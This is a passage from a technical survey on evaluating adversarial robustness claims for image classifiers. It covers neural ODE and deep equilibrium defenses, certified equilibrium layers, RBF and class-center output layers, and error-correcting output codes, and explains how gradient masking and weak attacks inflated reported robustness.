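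This explanation is probably incomplete. Each row of the solver comparison is a separately trained network that computes a different function, so the rows differ in more than their gradients. A single fixed Runge–Kutta step applied to dz/dt = −5z multiplies the input by 13.7 instead of shrinking it, so a coarse solver can destroy real stability as well as remove masking. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold also left SOBlock with 46.2%, although the attack should have improved greatly if loose steps were the main obstacle. C&W, which does not use the cross-entropy loss, broke SOBlock while following a gradient through the same solver, which suggests that the loss is also part of the problem.

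The C&W and SPSA results are enough to reject the claimed robustness, whatever the cause. To isolate the solver's effect, an evaluator could keep one trained network fixed and change only the backward pass. The forward pass would use the network's own adaptive solver, while the attack would compute gradients through many small fixed steps, a form of BPDA. To check quickly whether a gradient is usable, the evaluator could make a small change to the input and compare the actual change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient.

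### A resting point for every class

In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Kang, Ding and colleagues tried to place the features of real images at stable resting points, as in the z − z³ example. They call a resting point Lyapunov-stable if all eigenvalues of J, the matrix of derivatives of f at that point, have negative real parts. Nearby paths then eventually return to it.

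They may move away first. Take dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 100z₂ and dz₂/dt = −z₂. Both eigenvalues are −1, yet a perturbation of 0.01 in z₂ causes a shift of 0.37 in z₁ after one unit of time. The design, SODEF, imposes a stricter condition that rules this out, which is that each diagonal entry of J must be negative and larger in size than the rest of its row combined. Training adds three penalties to the usual loss ℓ:

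$$\ell + \alpha_1\|f(z(0))\| + \alpha_2 \exp\Big(\sum_i J_{ii}\Big) + \alpha_3 \exp\Big(\sum_i \big(-|J_{ii}| + \sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\big)\Big)$$

The first penalty makes the starting features nearly a resting point. The other two push the diagonal entries to be negative and dominant. These two penalties act on sums over all rows, so a few rows can violate the condition if others satisfy it by a wide margin. Kang and colleagues also proved that no continuous f can make every feature in a continuous region a stable resting point, so some boundary always remains. A fixed final layer whose class vectors lie as far apart as possible keeps the resting points of different classes separate.

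#### Robustness that appears with integration time

On CIFAR-100, they put SODEF on a network with ordinary training and attacked it with AutoAttack, using an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The result depended dramatically on the integration time T:

| Integration time | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 4.9% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 78.8% | 79.1% |

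The same network without an ODE layer scored 0%, an ordinary neural ODE 1.3% and TisODE 4.1%. Kang and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that stable dynamics need time to remove a perturbation, but gradients that fade with time would produce the same pattern. The test can't separate the two explanations because AutoAttack's only query attack had almost no effect in this setting. It left the undefended network with 84.5% accuracy, which the gradient attacks reduced to zero.

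#### SODEF on an adversarially trained network

A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Kang and colleagues froze a large CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, removed its final layer and added SODEF with T = 5. These are the accuracies at epsilon 8/255:

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| PGD with automatic steps, cross-entropy loss | 56.1% | 70.9% |
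| PGD with automatic steps, rescaled loss | 53.7% | 64.2% |
| Search for the smallest change | 54.2% | 82.9% |
| Square Attack | 59.1% | 62.2% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 53.7% | 57.8% |

SODEF's main reported gain was 4.1 points. The three gradient attacks were all stronger than Square Attack without SODEF but weaker than it with SODEF, which is the standard sign of gradient masking. With SODEF, the search for the smallest adversarial change almost stopped working, and the gain under Square Attack alone was 3.1 points. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.4% to 67.8%.

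Kang and colleagues also ran a transfer attack on a SODEF network that had not been adversarially trained. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy to 34%, while direct PGD at epsilon 0.1 left 55.6%. They suggested masking as one possible reason and pointed out that SODEF still did better than the other ODE networks. But the 55.6% clearly overestimates the network's robust accuracy, and the 34% is only an upper bound on it.

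For the TRADES version, the natural source of transfer examples is the TRADES network, because SODEF reuses nearly all of it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) ran AutoAttack's step-adjusting PGD on the TRADES classifier with a range of target losses, then tested SODEF on the resulting images. It evaluated several defenses that do extra computation at test time and concluded that none improved significantly on the static networks they started from.

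### Attacking the states inside a deep equilibrium model

DEQs are not robust to adversarial examples without adversarial training. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained one normally on CIFAR-10 to 92.5% clean accuracy, and a ten-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reviews earlier work and also concludes that DEQs need adversarial training or other help to be robust, but it warns that previous tests used inexact gradients.

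Adversarial training runs into the solver problem immediately. Yang, Pang and Liu trained a DEQ against ten-step PGD at epsilon 8/255, using the exact gradient, with eight solver iterations forward and seven backward. They measured how far each state was from a fixed point with the relative error

$$\frac{\|f_\theta(z_n; x) - z_n\|}{\|f_\theta(z_n; x)\|}$$

It never fell below 0.75, so the solver had not found a fixed point and the exact gradient was not exact. The attacks on this network gave the following accuracies:

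| Attack on the unconverged DEQ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2% |
| 10-step PGD, exact gradient | 80.0% |
| 1,000-step PGD, exact gradient | 80.1% |
| 10-step PGD, unrolled gradient | 37.1% |
| 1,000-step PGD, unrolled gradient | 36.4% |
| Square Attack | 6.0% |

Images attacked with the exact gradient were slightly easier to classify than clean ones. A gradient with the wrong sign, as in the −1.1z + x example, would have this effect. Training had used the same bad gradient to make its adversarial images, so the network had learned almost nothing about real adversarial images. Increasing the solver iterations to about 18 forward and 20 backward fixed the convergence problem. Training with the unrolled gradient fixed it with less computation, and the relative error fell to 0.04 after the usual eight iterations.

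#### Early exits and averaged states

Even when a DEQ converges, the gradient at the fixed point gives an attacker incomplete information because it ignores the earlier states that the solver passed through. These states have the same shape as the final one, so the DEQ can classify from any of them. Yang, Pang and Liu found that under standard PGD, some intermediate state was always more robust than the final one. They used this finding in two defenses, one that stops the solver early and one that averages all the states before classifying.

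To test the defenses fairly, they built attacks aimed at the intermediate states, with two ways of estimating a gradient there:

- The simultaneous adjoint updates a gradient estimate alongside each solver step, and reuses the approximate derivative matrix that Broyden's method already maintains.
- Unrolled intermediates start from an early state, apply f a few more times and backpropagate through those applications.

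They also averaged the gradients from all the states into one attack direction.

These attacks greatly reduced the early exit's robustness. A DEQ trained with 50 forward and 50 backward iterations scored 75.3% with an early exit when PGD attacked the final state through the simultaneous adjoint, but 12.4% when the attack targeted an intermediate state. The DEQ trained with unrolled gradients fell from 54.9% to 29.4% under the best PGD attack on an intermediate state, and to 25.4% under AutoAttack with the same gradients. The intermediate states had seemed more robust because the earlier attacks targeted a different state.

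Averaging held up better. For the DEQ trained with unrolled gradients, the strongest attack left 47.1% with averaging and 37.3% without it.

### DEQs beside ordinary networks of the same size

Yang, Pang and Liu matched one DEQ in size to a ResNet-18, at 10 million parameters, and a larger one to a WideResNet-34-10, at 48 million. All the networks were adversarially trained with PGD, and the figures for the ordinary networks came from an earlier benchmark. Each entry for a DEQ is its lowest accuracy under any variant of the attack.

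| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| DEQ, 10 million, final state | 78.0% | 42.7% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| DEQ, 10 million, averaged states | 79.7% | 47.1% | 48.4% | 47.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| DEQ, 48 million, final state | 82.9% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| DEQ, 48 million, averaged states | 81.2% | 51.7% | 54.1% | 51.7% |

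They describe the DEQs as competitive with ordinary networks or slightly better. The claim of "better" depends on the AutoAttack column, where the large DEQ leads by 1.9 points. But ten-step PGD lowered that DEQ's accuracy more than AutoAttack did, even though AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD. AutoAttack was missing adversarial examples, probably because it overfitted to an approximate gradient. Using the lower of the two robust accuracies for each network, the DEQs trail by 1.4 and 0.5 points, and they lose 3 to 5 points of clean accuracy. A DEQ that classifies its final state, as DEQs normally do, trails by 8 to 11 points.

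The true gap is probably larger. Each DEQ figure is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack, not the share of images that survived every attack. The attacks also never compute the loss of the averaged state. The averaged-gradient attack sums the gradients of separate losses, one for each state, and Feng and colleagues found that this weakens attacks on Bayesian averages. The averaged prediction comes from only eight solver iterations, so an attacker could get its gradient directly by backpropagating through all of them.

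#### Updating the input while the solver runs

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, says plainly that the earlier DEQs still fell behind ordinary networks. The follow-up adds two techniques. During training, it computes the loss on a randomly chosen intermediate state, so the training no longer protects only the last one. At test time, it alters the input while the solver runs, to reduce the entropy of the prediction

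$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where p_j is the probability of class j. Entropy is high when the network is undecided, and adversarial images tended to produce higher entropy than clean ones. Every few iterations the method takes gradient steps on the image to lower H, and keeps the total change within epsilon.

With PGD adversarial training and an early exit, the DEQ of ResNet-18 size had a robust accuracy of 47.6%, taking the lower of its results under PGD and AutoAttack. Training on random states raised this to 48.1%, and updating the input raised it to 49.3%. The ResNet-18 scored 48.5%, with five points more clean accuracy than the DEQ that updates its input. Given that gap in clean accuracy, the DEQ's 0.8-point lead in robust accuracy is not clearly an improvement, and training the ResNet-18 with a different balance between clean and robust accuracy could erase it.

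The input update also needs its own attack. Lowering the entropy strengthens whichever class is already ahead, so the update may help an attacker who has put a wrong class in front. Each update is a small optimization inside the network, and an attack that ignores it will probably overstate the accuracy. An evaluator would want to backpropagate through the updates, and also to test the model on adversarial examples made against the same DEQ with the updates switched off. This defense calls for the same caution as the test-time defenses in the 2022 study that retested SODEF.

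### Certified equilibrium layers

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on whether an attack's gradients are accurate. DEQs suit some proofs well because a condition on a single layer can control the fixed point. Most work on certified robustness for DEQs uses monotone DEQs, which restrict the weights so that a fixed point always exists and the solver can find it.

#### Lipschitz bounds

One type of proof limits how far the fixed point can move when the input moves. Suppose that changing z by some amount changes f by at most c times as much, with c below 1, and that changing x changes f by at most b times as much. Comparing the fixed points for inputs x and x′ gives

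$$\|z^* - z'^*\| \le c\,\|z^* - z'^*\| + b\,\|x - x'\| \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|z^* - z'^*\| \le \frac{b}{1-c}\,\|x - x'\|$$

The factor b/(1 − c) is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the layer can magnify any change. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the layer can at most double a change. Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks build such a limit into their weights. If the gap between the top two class scores can shrink by at most K times the length of the change, then a gap of m guarantees the label for every change shorter than m/K. K accounts for the final layer, which the stability arguments above do not, so large final weights raise K and weaken the guarantee.

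The guarantee suits the ℓ2 norm. Changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, which is 28 times as large as an ℓ2 change of 0.1.

#### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value across all allowed changes to the image. If the true class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, no allowed change can flip the prediction. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that these bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but that suitable training adapts a network so that they become tight.

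A fixed point can make the intervals too wide as well. Take f(z; x) = −0.5z + x, with x between 0.9 and 1.1. The fixed point is x/1.5, so it really lies between 0.60 and 0.73. Interval propagation treats the z on each side of the equation as if they could differ, and has to solve

$$l = -0.5u + 0.9, \qquad u = -0.5l + 1.1$$

for the lower bound l and the upper bound u. The answer is 0.47 to 0.87, three times too wide. The certificate remains valid, but it fails to cover many images that are in fact safe.

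*Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (2022) reports that robustly trained equilibrium-type networks are more robust than comparably trained ordinary networks, and that interval-type estimates are tighter than those from Lipschitz constants.

#### What a certificate covers, and its cost

*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) compared three ways of certifying a monotone DEQ on the first 100 test inputs. At a per-pixel limit of 0.1, none of the three certified a single input. PGD found adversarial examples for 85 of the 100, and the other 15 remained undecided. The method that certified the most inputs overall took 1,350 seconds per input, which would be about 156 days for a test set of 10,000 images on one machine. The Lipschitz method took 1,500 seconds in total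 but certified the fewest.

Randomized smoothing works with any network, with or without a monotone layer. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) applies it to DEQs. The solver adds to the usual computation because it must find a fixed point for each noisy copy in the vote. Failure to converge can affect the vote's accuracy, but the proof still holds provided that each copy's output depends only on that copy.

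## Checking redesigned output layers: RBF units, class centers and error-correcting codes

A numerical solver can spoil the gradient in the middle of a network. The last few operations, which turn features into class scores and scores into a loss, can also spoil it, even when every other layer is ordinary. Designers have replaced these operations because a standard classifier can be very confident about images unlike anything in its training set.

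A standard classifier ends in a linear layer and a softmax. For features h, class i gets the score s_i and the probability p_i:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose there are two classes, the biases b are zero and one class's logit is 2 higher than the other's. The softmax gives that class a probability of 88%. Doubling the features doubles the lead and raises the probability to 98%, and doubling them again raises it to 99.97%. Confidence keeps growing as the features grow, even when they are far from anything seen in training. The redesigned layers give each class a point, or a string of bits, and score the class by how close the network's output is to it.

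### RBF units

A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds most strongly at one point and fades with distance from it. Goodfellow and colleagues discussed shallow networks of the form

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\big((x-\mu)^{T}\beta\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

where μ is the unit's center and the matrix β makes the exponent negative everywhere else. With a single input and β = −1, the probability is 37% at a distance of 1 from the center, 1.8% at 2 and 0.01% at 3.

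They compared such a network with two softmax classifiers on MNIST, using FGSM at epsilon 0.25 and 10,000 images of random noise. A noise image counted as an error if the classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error under FGSM | Confidence in those errors | Error on noise | Confidence in those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
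| Deep network with softmax | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | – |

The RBF network's confidence averaged 60.6% on clean images but was much lower on the FGSM images it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" in this limited sense. But under the usual threat model, any wrong label counts as a successful attack, and a single gradient step made the network mislabel more than half the images. FGSM also only lowers the score of the true class. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would move the image toward the center of another class.

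RBF units generalize poorly, because a unit centered on one image of a digit responds weakly when the digit shifts or changes shape. A deep network in front of the units could solve this. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several, but every version that behaved enough like RBF units to resist attack fit its training data badly.

### Deep RBF networks

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, found a loss that made training work. Their network computes features f(x) with convolutional layers and then a distance for each class k:

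$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^{T} f(x) + b_k\|_p^p$$

A_k and b_k are learned, and the smallest distance decides the label. The training loss adds the distance for the true class to a penalty for every wrong class closer than a margin λ:

$$d_y(x) + \sum_{j \ne y} \max(0,\ \lambda - d_j(x))$$

If the smallest distance exceeds a threshold, the network rejects the image. On MNIST, the network reached 99.22% clean accuracy without rejection, compared with 99.06% for the same layers with a softmax. The adversarial tests used thresholds that lowered clean accuracy to 98% or 95%.

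Those tests covered the first 100 test images and used the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks. The table gives results for an iterated gradient attack that targeted each of the nine wrong classes. The size of a change to an image is its root mean square per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Wrong classes reached, out of 9 | Average size of successful changes |
|---|---|---|
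| Softmax | 1.03 | 0.050 |
| Softmax, trained with noise | 1.16 | 0.102 |
| Deep RBF, 98% threshold | 3.93 | 0.175 |
| Deep RBF, 98% threshold, trained with noise | 0.76 | 0.213 |
| Deep RBF, 95% threshold, trained with noise | 0.03 | 0.230 |

Without noise in training, the attack reached nearly four times as many wrong classes on the deep RBF network as on the softmax network, though it needed larger changes. The attack had no fixed epsilon, so these figures don't give a robust accuracy. It also seems weak, since an attack on an undefended network should reach far more than one target in nine. A stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that reaches a target, could often find adversarial examples for the deep RBF network. With noise in training and the 98% threshold, the average change it needed was 0.116 for the deep RBF network, compared with 0.075 for the softmax network.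 This is a modest improvement on an easy dataset, without adversarial training.

### When distances turn back into linear scores

The distances only limit confidence if their absolute size matters, as it does when a threshold rejects distant inputs. A softmax uses only the differences between scores. Take the score to be minus the squared distance from the features h to a center μ_i:

$$-\|h-\mu_i\|^2 = -\|h\|^2 + 2\mu_i \cdot h - \|\mu_i\|^2$$

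The first term is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. If all the centers have the same length, the last term cancels too. The layer is then linear, with weights 2μ_i, and its confidence again grows without limit. For example, with centers at +1 and −1 on a line, a feature at 1 gives the +1 class a lead of 4, and a feature at 10 gives it a lead of 40.

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that an ordinary softmax layer already scores each class by its distance to a point, plus a constant. Changing the scoring formula therefore does little by itself, and any robustness in a class-center design has to come from how it trains the features.

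### Training toward class centers

Pang and colleagues argued that the softmax loss trains features badly. It rewards a larger lead over the other classes, so features can lower it by drifting outward forever, which spreads the training images thinly over the feature space. Their Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss pulls the features toward a fixed center for the true class:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \frac{1}{2}\|h - \mu_y\|^2$$

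The centers are computed before training and stay fixed. They all have the same length, 10 in the main tests, and point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. With ten classes and a length of 10, every pair of centers is 14.9 apart. Fixing the centers also prevents a failure of an older center loss, which learns its centers and, when used alone, shrinks both the features and the centers to zero.

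Their case for robustness starts from earlier work showing that robust learning can need far more training images than ordinary learning. They reason that if the loss packs each class densely around its center, each image has enough neighbors in the feature space to learn from. But density in the feature space doesn't limit how far the features move when an attacker changes the pixels. A network can map each class to a tight cluster and still let a pixel change of 8/255 carry an image from one cluster to another.

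Mustafa and colleagues proposed a related prototype loss in 2019. It learns the centers during training, and it pulls features toward their own class's center and pushes them away from the others. It is applied at several layers alongside the usual softmax loss. The learned centers are not secret, because an attacker with the weights can read them. Pang and colleagues claimed a larger gain than this method on CIFAR-100, but measured their own gain with attacks that later proved too weak.

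In the main CIFAR-10 test, an MMC network without adversarial training kept 24.8% accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD at epsilon 8/255. The same network kept 3.6% with a softmax loss and 18.4% with centers in random directions. Clean accuracy was nearly equal for the MMC and softmax networks, at 92.7% and 92.9%.

### How the attack loss fails at the output

Tramèr and colleagues found that one of the MMC network's scores was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Each score is the negative squared distance from the features to a class center. The centers are 14.9 apart, so features exactly on their own center score 0 for that class and about −222 for every other.

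Such scores break the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the image x is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x s_i$$

The probability of each wrong class is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The true class then has a probability of exactly 1, the loss is zero, and every term of the gradient is zero. PGD therefore has no direction to follow, even though the scores still change with the image.

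Dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, but it shrinks the true class's lead to 2. With ten classes, the true class then gets a probability of 45%, and the gradient is no longer zero. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the scores by a large constant, accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. The drop proved that the earlier attack had missed adversarial examples, but most of the measured robustness remained, so underflow was only a small part of the problem.

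They then attacked the rule the network actually uses, which is to pick the nearest center. For each wrong class t, PGD minimized

$$\|h(x) - \mu_t\|^2$$

Accuracy at epsilon 0.031 (about 8/255) fell below 0.5%.

The geometry suggests why aiming at one center works so much better than rescaling. With squared distances as scores, the cross-entropy gradient pushes the features in the direction

$$\sum_i p_i\,\mu_i - \mu_y$$

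When the nine wrong classes are equally likely, this points from the true center straight toward the origin, where all ten classes tie. The origin is 10 away, but the boundary with any single wrong class is only 7.5 away, halfway to that class's center, so the targeted attack has less distance to cover.

### Two accounts of the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included no adaptive attack, which seems too harsh because the paper by Pang and colleagues describes two. In the untargeted attack, PGD maximizes the MMC loss for the true class, and in the targeted attack, it minimizes the MMC loss for a target class, the same objective that later broke the defense.

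The untargeted objective is an inconsistent loss, because a correctly classified point can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. If two class centers lie at +10 and −10 on a line and an image's features are at its own center, +10, moving the features to +25 raises the loss to 112.5 but leaves the label right. Moving them to −1 raises the loss to only 60.5 but makes the label wrong. If both points are within reach, maximizing the loss favors +25, where the attack fails. The published results show a sign of this problem. At epsilon 16/255, accuracy was 17.5% under untargeted PGD and 13.4% under targeted PGD, although the untargeted attack has the easier task because any wrong label counts as success.

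The targeted version left 26.6% accuracy at 8/255, so it succeeded on about 73% of images. Pang and colleagues seem to have aimed at one target class per image, while Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine. If the nine attempts were independent, all of them would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. They are not independent, but trying every class could account for most of the difference.

Pang and colleagues also ran the query attack SPSA to check for gradient masking. The model's accuracy under attack fell from 57% to 37% as they raised the number of samples per step from 128 to 8,192, and they took the fact that it approached the PGD result as evidence of real robustness. A query attack doesn't rely on the model's gradient, but if it maximizes the same inconsistent loss, it stops at the same harmless points.

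### A loss that ignores the scale

Croce and Hein designed the second loss in AutoAttack for networks with extreme scores. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i \ne y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

where s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. It is positive only when the label is wrong. For scores of 0, −200 and −210, with the first class correct, DLR is −0.95, and dividing all three by 100 leaves it unchanged. The simpler margin loss, which is the numerator alone, does change with the scale. In their tests on 43 models, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and it was never more than five points better.

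An evaluator of any new output layer should therefore print the scores for a few images before running an attack. The deep RBF networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues show the same warning sign. Their margins were as large as 550, and their average confidence was up to 10¹³⁵ times higher on clean images than on adversarial ones. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a ratio that large, so an attack that used those confidences would run into the same underflow.

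### Error-correcting output codes

An error-correcting output code gives each class a string of bits, its codeword, and a separate yes-or-no classifier learns to predict each bit. To label an image, the network collects the classifiers' answers into a string and picks the class whose codeword differs from it in the fewest places, a count called the Hamming distance. Dietterich and Bakiri introduced the method in the 1990s for problems with many classes.

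For example, take four classes with these five-bit codewords:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | 00000 |
| Dog | 11100 |
| Ship | 00111 |
| Truck | 11011 |

Any two codewords differ in at least three places. If one classifier errs on a cat and the answers are 00100, the nearest codeword is still the cat's. If the first classifier errs as well, the answers are 10100, which is one place from dog and two from cat, and the label is wrong. In general, a code with minimum distance d corrects

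$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

errors, because a string with that many errors is still closer to its own codeword than to any other.

The rule comes from communication, where noise flips bits at random. Suppose 16 classifiers each err on 5% of images, independently, and the code has a minimum distance of 8. The code corrects up to three errors, and more than three occur on only 0.7% of images. An attacker, however, can fool several classifiers with a single change to the image, and can target the bits that separate the true class from its nearest neighbor. Four such errors produce a tie between the two classes. The code therefore helps only if the attacker cannot cause four such errors at once, and the formula provides no evidence about that.

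Verma and Swami proposed error-correcting codes as a defense in 2019. They expected classifiers with different tasks to have different weaknesses, which would make them hard to fool at the same time. To save computation, they let groups of four classifiers share most of their layers. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 57.4% accuracy at epsilon 0.031 without adversarial training.

### Nearly 40% accuracy at epsilon 0.5

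Verma and Swami's own plot of accuracy against epsilon should have raised doubts. Their network still had nearly 40% accuracy at epsilon 0.5, where a deterministic ten-class network cannot exceed 10%. They saw accuracy drop quickly as epsilon grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the curve never reached zero.

They found the cause in the code. Each classifier's raw output went through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. Each step can lose information. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 is exactly 1, and its computed slope is exactly zero. A confident classifier therefore passes no gradient back to the image, even though a different image would change its answer.

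The attack removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy at epsilon 0.031 fell from 57% to below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran PGD from five random starting points for each, and counted an image as broken if the network misclassified it at any step. These ordinary refinements reduced accuracy to below 5%.

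### Codes with independent classifiers

The shared layers may have been the weak point of the 2019 design, because classifiers that share features also share weaknesses. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested this by training every classifier separately. They also removed the operations that had masked the gradient and used attacks modeled on those of Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their per-pixel attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at epsilon 0.031, without adversarial training:

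| Network | Clean | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 softmax networks, averaged | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| 16-bit code, layers shared in groups of four | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| 16-bit code, layers shared in pairs | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| 16-bit code, independent classifiers | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| 32-bit code, independent classifiers | 86.6% | 25.0% |
| 64-bit code, independent classifiers | 87.5% | 23.6% |

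The averaged softmax networks are a good baseline for the 16-bit code because they use the same number of networks and nearly the same design. The code beat them by 26 points, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the classifiers shared layers. With shared features, the attack usually flipped as many bits as separate the two nearest codewords, so it seems to have pushed the output all the way to another class's codeword. With independent classifiers, it more often flipped close to the minimum number of bits needed to change the predicted class.

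Longer codes did not help, although the 64-bit code corrects 15 errors and the 16-bit code only three. The attacker has to flip about a quarter of the bits in either case. Philippon and Gagné think the short code did best because its classifiers' tasks differed more from one another.

The 26.4% accuracy is probably still too high. The attack used 200 PGD steps, each a third of epsilon. Accuracy was 41.1% if the attack returned its last image and 26.4% if it returned the last image that had fooled the network. So on about 15% of the images, PGD found an adversarial example and then moved to an image that the network classified correctly, which suggests that the steps were too large or that the loss gave poor directions. The attacks were also all untargeted, and targeting each of the nine wrong classes was one of the refinements that cut the 2019 design's accuracy from below 20% to below 5%.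 Accuracy did fall to about zero at epsilon 0.08, so the network passes the test that the earlier one failed, but this rules out only the crudest masking.

### What these layers add to adversarial training

Pang and colleagues trained matched pairs of networks, with the MMC loss and with softmax cross-entropy, on ten-step PGD examples at epsilon 8/255. They did this once with targeted and once with untargeted attacks in training. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, with 50-step PGD for the tests:

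| Training attack and loss | Clean | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, softmax | 83.7% | 47.8% | 69.8% | 16.0% | 31.2% |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% | 67.0% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| Untargeted, softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 69.4% | 21.5% | 38.5% |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 70.1% | 27.7% | 39.9% |

When both networks train on untargeted attacks, the MMC loss adds 1.1 points of accuracy over softmax at 8/255. Clean accuracy also rises by 0.9 points, so about half of that gain comes from better classification in general. The gain appears larger, at 5.7 points, when both train on targeted attacks, but that softmax baseline is weak because it never trained against the untargeted attack used in the test. The softmax network trained on untargeted attacks scores 53.9%, slightly more than the MMC network trained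 on targeted ones.

The 29-point gain at 16/255 looks like a failure of the attack. Switching from a targeted attack to an untargeted one, which accepts any wrong label, cuts the softmax network's accuracy from 31.2% to 16.0% but makes no difference to the MMC network's. This is what one would expect if the untargeted attack were maximizing an inconsistent loss. The same attack produced the figures at 8/255, so the 1.1-point gain there may not be real either.

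These tests predate AutoAttack, but the comparison is easy to repeat with it. Because the centers have equal length, an evaluator can replace the distances with the linear scores 2μ_i · h and run AutoAttack on both networks with no other change. The adaptive attack on the MMC network should then be PGD toward each of the nine wrong centers, and its counterpart on the softmax network should use the margin loss toward each wrong class.

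The evidence for error-correcting codes lacks a baseline. Philippon and Gagné tried two ways to train their 16-bit code on adversarial examples. The first attacks the whole ensemble and trains every classifier on the resulting images. They argue that this wastes training, because the attack needs to fool only a few classifiers and the images are of little use for training the others. The second makes separate adversarial examples for each classifier.

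| Adversarial examples in training | PGD steps in training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the whole ensemble | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| Against the whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| Against the whole ensemble | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% |
| Against each classifier | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| Against each classifier | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |

Separate examples clearly work better, by seven or eight points. But Philippon and Gagné did not adversarially train a softmax network, or 16 of them, for comparison, and they did not run AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' single network from 2017 had 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best code had 44.2% accuracy under a weaker attack, and its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. The networks differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the code adds anything to adversarial training.

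Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, reported that their code network with adversarial training beat adversarial training alone by about 18 points. They generated training examples by attacking the whole ensemble, the same method that gave Philippon and Gagné's code at most 36.4% accuracy under attack. They also reported a 17.4-point lead over Verma and Swami's design on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but this is weak evidence of robustness because that design keeps less than 5% accuracy under a proper attack. The 18-point gain over adversarial training still needs to be confirmed with an attack on the raw classifier outputs that targets every wrong codeword.

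*Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codewords, which earlier designers chose at random or built by hand. Learned codewords may separate the classes better, but they raise the number of errors an attacker must cause only if the classifiers also fail separately. The right baseline for any such design is an ensemble with as many softmax networks as the design has classifiers, each trained on its own adversarial examples.

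## Checking defenses that reject inputs: capsule networks and reconstruction

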